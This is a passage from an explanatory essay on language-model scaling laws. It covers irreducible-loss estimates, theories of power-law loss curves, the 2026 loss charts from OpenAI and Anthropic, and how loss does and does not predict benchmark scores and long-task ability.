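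The Chinchilla formula may have the wrong shape for ordinary text too. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data and recovered an $E$ of 1.817, so that number is repeatable. But a small neural network trained to predict the losses had about half the formula's squared error on held-out runs. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula assumes a single exponent for all sizes. If the shape is wrong, the small standard error on $E$ understates the uncertainty.

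Several floors can fit the same data, even with the same formula. A lower floor with a shallower slope can produce nearly the same curve over the measured range as a higher floor with a steeper slope, though the curves diverge beyond that range. The two Chinchilla fits follow this pattern, since the one with the lower floor also has the smaller data exponent.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts can differ between curves that fit the same training runs. They first fitted four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data, with the standard procedure, which starts from a grid of guesses for the curve's constants, improves each guess step by step, and keeps the best. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic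 fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. To separate the causes, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a search that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any fit in a box could have, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit found so far. This puts a guaranteed limit on how far the final fit's error is from the minimum. On artificial data, two fits guaranteed to be within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold in compute. Better fitting software helps, but only measurements at larger scales are sure to tell such curves apart.

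### A floor in bits per byte

The losses so far are per token, which makes them hard to compare between model families. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte passage is 600 bits. If its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, makes 250 pieces, the loss is 2.4 bits per token and the perplexity is 5.3. If another tokenizer makes 200 pieces and the total stays at 600 bits, the loss is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8. The predictions are equally good, but each token in the second case covers more text. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.6 bits in both cases:

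$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues used different texts and a different tokenizer from Kaplan and colleagues, so it means little that their floor of 1.69 is close to the 1.7 at which Kaplan and colleagues' trend lines crossed.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimate the lowest reachable loss at 0.46 bits per byte from their best fit, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.48. They fitted a separate curve to the losses of each of five groups of public models, but required all five curves to level off at the same loss. They measured the losses on web pages from an August 2026 crawl, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the pages in training.

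Even on these pages, the floor per token depends on the tokenizer. Pythia's tokens averaged 4.70 bytes and those of another family, Delphi, averaged 4.92, so the same floor per byte is 1.49 per token for Pythia and 1.56 for Delphi, in natural-log units. That difference is almost half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor in the refit.

The top of the range is 0.48, the lowest loss any model had reached on these pages, because the floor cannot be higher than that. The best model's loss might therefore already be at the floor, or it might still be able to fall by 22%. Under the central estimate, it could fall by 5%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the uncertain floor their most important limitation, and OpenAI has also said it doesn't know the floor of its own test data.

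A separate estimate used educational web pages and limited models to 512 bytes of context. The estimated floor was 0.59 bits per byte, and the best model reached 0.64. The higher floor is probably due in part to the shorter context, though the pages also differ.

These floors are uncertain, but they are far below the loss of human predictors. Shannon's upper estimate from people guessing letters was 1.3 bits per character, and a character of English is usually one byte. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, has a loss of 1.32 bits per byte on the August 2026 pages. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and Shannon left out capitals and punctuation. Still, if the curves leveled off at human performance, they should have done so at about 1.3 bits per byte, and the best model is at 0.48.

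### Where the curve comes from

A theory that explained the shape of the curve could determine the lowest reachable loss and the exponents without extrapolation. Several researchers have tried to derive scaling laws from the statistics of text. Cagnetta and colleagues derived the data exponent this way in 2026, and Majumdar tries to derive both exponents.

Majumdar's theory treats the regularities in text as a list that runs from the most widespread to the rarest. The prevalence of the $k$th pattern falls as $k^{-\nu}$, and its contribution to prediction falls as $k^{-\mu}$. With $D$ tokens, a model can learn roughly the first $D^{1/\nu}$ patterns, because rarer ones occur too seldom. The patterns it has not learned then contribute a loss proportional to

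$$\sum_{k > D^{1/\nu}} k^{-\mu} \propto D^{-(\mu-1)/\nu}$$

This is the data term of the Chinchilla formula, with $\beta = (\mu-1)/\nu$. A similar count of how many patterns fit into $N$ parameters gives the size term. The remaining term is the entropy, which more data and parameters don't affect.

According to this theory, the curve slows down because the remaining patterns are rare, and it doesn't change in any special way at the point where a person would stop finding them. But the theory derives the power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. Majumdar checks the theory against the ratio of the two refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.95. This is a weak test because two quantities in the theory can be adjusted to match that one number.

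Barkeshli and colleagues found that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. They built a random network of about 8,000 points, each linked to 13 others on average, and generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next point. At a point with 13 links, each link is equally likely, so the lowest possible loss there is the natural logarithm of 13, about 2.56. The models' loss fell towards the lowest possible value as a power law in both the amount of data and model size, and an exponential curve fitted much worse.

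This leaves the origin of scaling laws unsettled. It also shows that the shape of the curve need not depend on human ability, because the loss flattens in the same way on these sequences, which no human wrote.

### From the floor to a ceiling on reliability

Majumdar also uses the entropy to set a limit on what models can do. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the desired output. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that the prompt removes:

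$$R^* = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Suppose there are four equally likely answers, which is two bits of uncertainty, and the prompt rules out two of them. One bit remains, so $R^*$ is 0.5. A larger model cannot get past this limit, because processing a prompt cannot add information about the answer.

Supplying a document that settles which of the two answers is right closes the gap and raises the ceiling to 1, but no document would help if the answers are two endings to a story and readers' tastes differ. Majumdar therefore puts the ceiling at 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code. For medical diagnosis it can reach 1 with enough tests, and for creative writing it always stays below 1.

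A model that doesn't know a fact has reducible loss, which training can remove. The capital of Kenya, for example, is the same every time someone asks, so the answer has no entropy given the question. Majumdar instead counts missing world knowledge as part of the uncertainty in factual questions.

The ceiling also measures agreement with a reference answer rather than quality, so a model that wrote a better ending than the reference would still be marked wrong. Majumdar finds that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so at near-perfect scores. This fits the theory, but it could also result from how people or models mark writing.

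For long outputs, Majumdar derives a steeper limit. If each token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of making the output unacceptable, the chance that an output of $L$ tokens is acceptable is at most about $e^{-\varepsilon L}$. For 1,000 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, that chance is at most about 37%. The derivation assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier error. This assumption fails for a system that checks and corrects its work, and Majumdar shows that a reliable checker slows the decline.

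None of this implies a cap at human level. The ceiling for a formal proof is 1 even if no person can find the proof. Where the ceiling is below 1, it applies equally to a person who sees only the same prompt.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the "Direct Approach", which uses the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss to estimate how much compute it would take to produce text that nobody could tell from human writing.

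A judge who knows both the true probabilities and the model's could read a human text and, after each token, update the odds that a person rather than the model wrote it. On average, each token raises the logarithm of those odds by the reducible loss, which is the divergence of the model from the text. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 requires a total rise of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. That takes about 29 tokens at Chinchilla's refitted reducible loss of 0.157, or 20 with the unrounded original constants.

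For example, for the judge to need all of a 10,000-token scientific paper, the reducible loss must be as low as 0.00046. Under the refit, reaching that loss takes about $10^{38}$ operations, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, compared with around $2\times10^{25}$ for GPT-4. The original constants give about $10^{41}$, more than a thousand times as many, even though the two fits' predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by less than 3%.

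People are much worse judges than this ideal one, so the Direct Approach includes a slowdown factor. If human judges need ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge, the required compute under the refit falls by a factor of about 400,000, to roughly $2\times10^{32}$.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the compute needed to automate a task, because a model could do a scientist's work without writing exactly as scientists do. The bound depends on the estimate of $E$ being correct and on the scaling law holding until the reducible loss is more than 300 times smaller than Chinchilla's. It also relies on loss to measure how easily a judge can identify human text. How easily a judge can identify the model's text depends on the divergence in the opposite direction, which loss does not measure, though the two divergences are close when the model is nearly perfect.

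The method uses human-level text as its target, so it cannot show whether progress would stop there. It does estimate the compute needed to reach the endpoint of Cotton-Barratt's argument, a model that reproduces the distribution of human text. Even coming close would take far more compute than any training run so far. Such a model would also match human text only if its outputs were used without selection. Someone who sampled a hundred proofs from it and kept one that passed a proof checker would get better results than the typical person whose writing it reproduces.

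## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to loss curves from models they had trained for that purpose. Companies rarely publish the losses of the models they sell, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in late 2026. OpenAI published first, on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki treats a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his view, training the compressor produces the intelligence that most other techniques in AI development only harness, so progress in compression is what developers should track. He hoped that laboratories would agree on common limits on loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

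The chart covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one after pretraining, as a base model, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on both companies' charts, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an internal model that OpenAI had not released by November. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.732 means 48%.

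Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published an analysis of the chart. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the internal model. The breakpoint fell in February 2026. Before it, the loss dropped by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken six and a half years at the earlier rate, compared with 11 months at the later one. METR puts the ratio anywhere from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

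The curve steepened as models were passing experts in some fields. At a loss of about 0.76, an OpenAI model began solving long-open mathematical problems. No mathematician had solved them, so the model had passed the best people in the field on this task. If learning levelled off at human level, the curve should have been flattening by then.

The chart has no human baseline, and nobody has measured how well programmers predict the next token of OpenAI's code. If the results of the guessing games on web text carry over to code, even GPT-3.5 was far better at this than programmers are.

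### The wall of 2024 and 2025

A year earlier, the same chart would have looked like a plateau. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Rumours of a slowdown spread in 2024, and news articles often linked them to scaling laws. GPT-4 had already passed professional exams written for people, so a curve that flattened at that point was roughly what one would expect from Cotton-Barratt's argument.

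The claim that pretraining had "hit a wall" could mean that extra compute no longer lowered the loss. It could also mean that OpenAI, for whatever reason, wasn't producing better base models. On a chart with dates along the bottom, these look the same. Suppose the reducible loss follows a power law in effective compute:

$$L(t) - E = k\,[A(t)\,C(t)]^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C(t)$ is the compute used to train a model at time $t$, $A(t)$ is how efficiently training methods at that time use it, and $k$ is a constant. The curve flattens if $\gamma$ drops towards zero, which would be a real knee in the scaling law. It also flattens if $A \times C$ stops growing, but in that case the scaling law still holds.

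GPT-4.5 helps to separate the two. It was a larger model, and in early 2025, in the middle of the flat stretch, it had a loss of 0.876 when its neighbours on the chart were at about 0.90. More compute was evidently still lowering the loss. GPT-5.5 reached about the same level a year or so later.

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes both the flat stretch and the drop to a backlog of unused research and compute. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw describes as common knowledge, but its research continued and its compute grew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the accumulated ideas and then use the spare compute in a few quick, perhaps overlapping,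 increases in scale. gw guesses that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, which would have been enough time, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw offers this as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The steep part of the curve could be a late return to an old trend. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in 44 months, or about 0.041 a year. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it fell by about 0.08. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so that step took at most 15 months, a rate of at least 0.064 a year. OpenAI's average progress since GPT-4 has therefore been slower than its progress before GPT-4. If the recent steep stretch is a return to the earlier trend, the slope should ease when the backlog runs out, though it may not if AI systems are now speeding up the research itself.

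Either way, the flat stretch was temporary. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, took the chart as confirmation. OpenAI's base models had stalled for nearly three years, though, as some people thought.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was also lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them.

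| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
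| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this gap doesn't show whose models predict code better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, points out that only the slopes are comparable, because each company tests on its own code. Even the slopes depend on each company's tokenizer, since these are losses per token.

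Percentages avoid this problem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out within weeks of each other in mid-2024. Between then and the internal models of November 2026, loss fell by 19% at both companies, from 0.904 to 0.732 at OpenAI and from 0.279 to 0.225 at Anthropic. The close match is partly luck, since the percentages depend on how much of each company's code is unpredictable. The timing also differed, with nearly all of OpenAI's fall coming in 2026, excluding GPT-4.5, and more than half of Anthropic's coming by April of that year.

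Anthropic's loss curve is evidence against a human-level barrier as the cause of OpenAI's flat stretch. Such a barrier should have stalled both companies' models at a similar stage, but Anthropic's loss kept falling except during the eight months of the three Sonnets. The cause was probably specific to OpenAI, as the backlog theory implies.

Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily before. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. That doubling in the rate relies heavily on models Anthropic has not released. The loss fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, about half of the total fall since April.

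Neither company's curve is a scaling law, because both plot loss against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Training runs may not have grown as much as the falling losses suggest. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That limit is less than five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. Kaplan credits better algorithms, which he thinks have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have. Much of the progress has therefore come from $A$ in the formula above. Without figures for both $A$ and $C$, nobody can calculate from these curves whether $\gamma$ has changed.

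### Reasons to doubt the shape of the curve

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set makes the level of every point uncertain. It affects the differences between points less, because all the models are tested on the same code, and an unusually difficult file would raise all their losses together. An artefact could change the curve's shape only if it affected older and newer models differently.

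A change of tokenizer could make the start of the flat stretch look flatter than it was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary, o200k, and the chart may not correct for the switch. Suppose the newer tokens cover 5% more code on average (an invented figure). GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be equivalent to 0.956 in the new tokens, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of about 0.05 that the chart doesn't show. The tokenizer would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to one with shorter tokens.

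Changes in how a company trains its models could also move the points on its loss curve. Kaplan objects to a limit on loss partly because developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines at the end of pretraining, add training objectives other than predicting the next token, or let the test data drift away from the format the model was trained to expect. These changes would not necessarily weaken the model that customers eventually use. A company might also make some of them for ordinary engineering reasons, which would shift its curve without a matching change in ability.

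The mix of training text could also affect the curve. Raschka expects some of the coming gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its loss on code would have fallen faster than its loss on novels or legal judgments, and we couldn't tell from a curve measured only on one company's code.

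The most important unknown is the entropy of the test data, which sets the floor for the loss. OpenAI's newest model has a loss of 0.732, so the floor should be no higher than about that, but it could be much lower. The table shows what three assumed floors would imply.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss of GPT-4o | Reducible loss of GPT-6.2 Astra | Reducible loss of the internal model | Share removed in the last step |
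|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 0.232 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 48% |

If the floor is 0.7, the internal model removed almost half of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining reducible loss, although total loss fell by only 0.029. The errors left at that stage would tend to be difficult ones, such as failing to predict a line of a program that took an engineer a day to get right. A small fall in loss near the floor could therefore accompany a large gain in ability. The curve would also have to flatten before loss fell another 0.032, because the code is partly unpredictable.

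The assumed floor also affects how much progress the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra implies. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a compute exponent of 0.178, though it describes ordinary text and is only a rough guide to code. Using that exponent and a floor of 0.5, the fall requires about 12 times the effective compute. That is modest for two and a half years, given that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3. With a floor of 0.7, the fall requires almost 900 times the effective compute, which would strongly suggest an unusual burst of progress.

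### Equal loss, unequal ability

When OpenAI published the chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan's main, related objection to relying on loss is that it measures the base model and so does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The examples in his post use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

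| Model | Loss on its maker's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 and scored 12 points less.

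Models with identical losses may well share the same base model, or have nearly the same one. If so, several consecutive points at 0.904 are one measurement plotted more than once rather than repeated failures to lower the loss. The flat stretch is therefore weaker evidence of a barrier than it appears.

Models' capabilities also improved quickly during this period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss had been flat for about a year. On METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. It would have been badly wrong to infer from the flat loss curve that capabilities were levelling off.

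A sharp fall in loss also does not imply faster gains in capability. When OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching break in trend. Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's models also rose faster while the loss was flat than while it fell. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months and the loss did not change. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, the score rose by 27 points in 19 months and the loss fell by 0.141.

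nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread with comments running into late 2026, breaks the index down by company. The speed-up of 2024 belonged to OpenAI, whose scores began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's showed no such change then, but roughly doubled their own pace in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. For OpenAI, the flat loss leaves little room for pretraining as the cause. Anthropic's case is less clear-cut, since its loss was falling throughout and fell faster soon afterwards.

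In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that loss and capability scores may diverge because models differ both in how well they predict and in how effectively they use a long output, for instance to reason in steps or to check and revise an answer. Scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length depend on both abilities, while a base model's loss mainly reflects prediction. OpenAI's models improved in their use of long outputs from 2024 and in prediction from 2026, which would produce one steep curve at a time. METR marks the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

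Two other findings are consistent with this. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without any written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes one index, based on WeirdML, that did not speed up with the reasoning models. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch's explanation is that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions.

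The loss is still relevant. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka is struck by how well it still tracks the performance people perceive. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss has mostly gone with higher scores. The November internal model has a loss 0.012 below Fable 5.2's and scores 6.9 points higher. One exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

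Outsiders can estimate how much progress happens without any change in loss for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that in open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data, which eases the worry about relying on code alone. Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to the leading closed models, especially if pretraining stopped improving and developers had only the other methods left. If it did, capability would keep rising at about half its recent speed even after the loss had stopped falling.

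## Predicting test scores from loss

Loss did not track capability in the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. It predicts scores better within one family of models, trained the same way at different sizes, and developers use it to forecast a large model's test score before they pay to train the model. They usually start by training small models and fitting a scaling law to the losses, which predicts the large model's loss. Then they plot the small models' scores against their losses, fit a curve, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

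The second curve is usually S-shaped. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the traditional form, in which $L$ is the loss on the test questions themselves:

$$\text{score} \approx a\,\sigma\big(b\,(L-l_0)\big)+c, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a+c$ is the highest score the curve allows, $l_0$ is the loss halfway up, and $b$, which is negative, sets the steepness. On an invented multiple-choice test with $c=0.25$, $a=0.70$, $l_0=1$ and $b=-8$, the score rises from 26% to 60% when the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Another drop of 0.5 raises it to 94%, and a third adds one point. The loss fell by the same amount each time, so the plateau comes entirely from the second step, converting loss to score. The plateau's height depends on the test, and a maximum of 95% might mean that some of the official answers are wrong.

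The fitted S-curve is sensitive to the starting guesses for its constants. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) therefore predicts the logarithm of accuracy from compute instead of from loss, using a power law fitted to models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested the two-step method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. They used an exponential curve for the second step:

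$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Err is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks, and $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. A fit to six smaller models predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value. Training the six models together took a twentieth of the compute used for the larger one.

That precision was partly luck. The prediction was off by 0.14% and 2.94% for models of the same size trained on the other two collections. When the team left the largest of the six small models out of the second fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse, with errors from 2% to 82% on the four tasks the team reported separately. The 17 tasks were also relatively easy to forecast, because the team had kept only those on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat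 chance by ten points.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the same models' results on all 46 tasks that Gadre's team had measured. Scores improved smoothly as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The researchers sorted the curves by eye, so another team might classify a few differently.

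The shape of a curve also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre's team but improved steadily in another group's data, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's data because the models' losses were too close together. A curve can therefore look flat just because the models compared were too similar.

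None of these bends can be a human-level plateau. The largest model took about $6\times10^{21}$ operations to train, some 3,500 times fewer than GPT-4, and many of the flat curves are near chance level. These results show how often a score curve bends for reasons unrelated to human performance.

The method also assumes that models with equal loss have equal ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that this holds across different sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, if the models were pretrained on the same data. Companies change their data between models and add reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a curve fitted to one generation may not fit the next.

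### The best score for a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high scores get among models pretrained with a given amount of compute, without using loss. They collected results for about 5,000 existing open-weight models and tested some 2,000 more. Most of the models had gone through post-training, the further training developers do after pretraining, for example to make a model follow instructions. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-curve, which they call the capability boundary, to the 98th percentile of scores as a function of the logarithm of compute.

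They then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at $10^{24}$ operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
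| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Moved slightly, early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Kept moving up |

"Stable" means that the same compute kept giving about the same best score. Even the stable boundaries rise with compute, but knowing the compute improved predictions only moderately. In the next period, the share of models under the S-curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

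In a separate fit by model size, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise comes from extra compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,900, according to Gadre and colleagues. But the MATH boundary also rose at fixed compute, mainly for the models trained with the most compute. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and well below it on MATH, so post-training probably explains much of the movement. The 2024 MATH boundary was not the limit of what that compute could achieve, since later models passed it within a year or two.

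### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

As in the Nairobi example, average loss barely registers a skill that few tokens depend on. Suppose that 1% of tokens carry a skill, such as the results in worked calculations. A model's loss on them falls from 2.0 to 0.5, and its loss on all other text stays the same. The probability it typically gives to the right token in those places rises from 14% to 61%, which could be the difference between guessing and mostly knowing. The average loss falls by

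$$0.01 \times (2.0 - 0.5) = 0.015$$

This is about half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model, and half the standard error of the refitted Chinchilla floor. A model could therefore seem to have reached the floor even if it had learned none of the skill, so a nearly flat loss curve doesn't prove that ability has reached its limit.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual S-curve fits for assuming that average loss is enough to predict every score, and instead predicts scores from the losses on individual tokens. Averaging the scores causes a similar problem. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* (2024), Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues invented ten systems of increasing size and a test with an easier and a harder group of questions. Average scores rise in a straight line across the seven smallest systems. Extending that line gives wrong predictions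 for the three largest, because they can no longer improve on the easier questions and are still improving slowly on the harder ones.

Ability can also grow faster than accuracy per step when a task has many steps. Suppose that one mistake ruins the result, as in Majumdar's limit on long outputs. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. For a task of 20 steps, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 36% ($0.95^{20}$) to 82% ($0.99^{20}$).

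Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $s=0.5$, a model with 95% accuracy per step can complete about 14 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.9% about 693. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like a curve flattening just below 100%.

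Real models don't have constant accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would get every total right through 15 turns in 86% of runs, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped, and larger models were no less affected.

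Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this weakness. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps at once, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. So the formula $p^t$, which relies on single-step accuracy, overestimates how long a task a model can finish if its errors lead it to make more, and underestimates it if the model catches them.

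A low floor on loss doesn't prove that ability is unlimited. In the formula from Gadre's team, a model that reached the irreducible loss $E$ would still have an error rate of $\epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma E}$, which need not be zero. On some of the 46 tasks, scores fell as the loss improved.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used the word "emergent" for abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks among the examples. On a typical graph, scores stay at chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise sharply. Many people concluded that nobody could forecast what the next model would be able to do.

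Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric produced the apparent jumps. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) summarise the evidence in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when the score counted only fully correct answers, but the same models improved gradually when it counted how many tokens were wrong. Schaeffer's team also produced sudden "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

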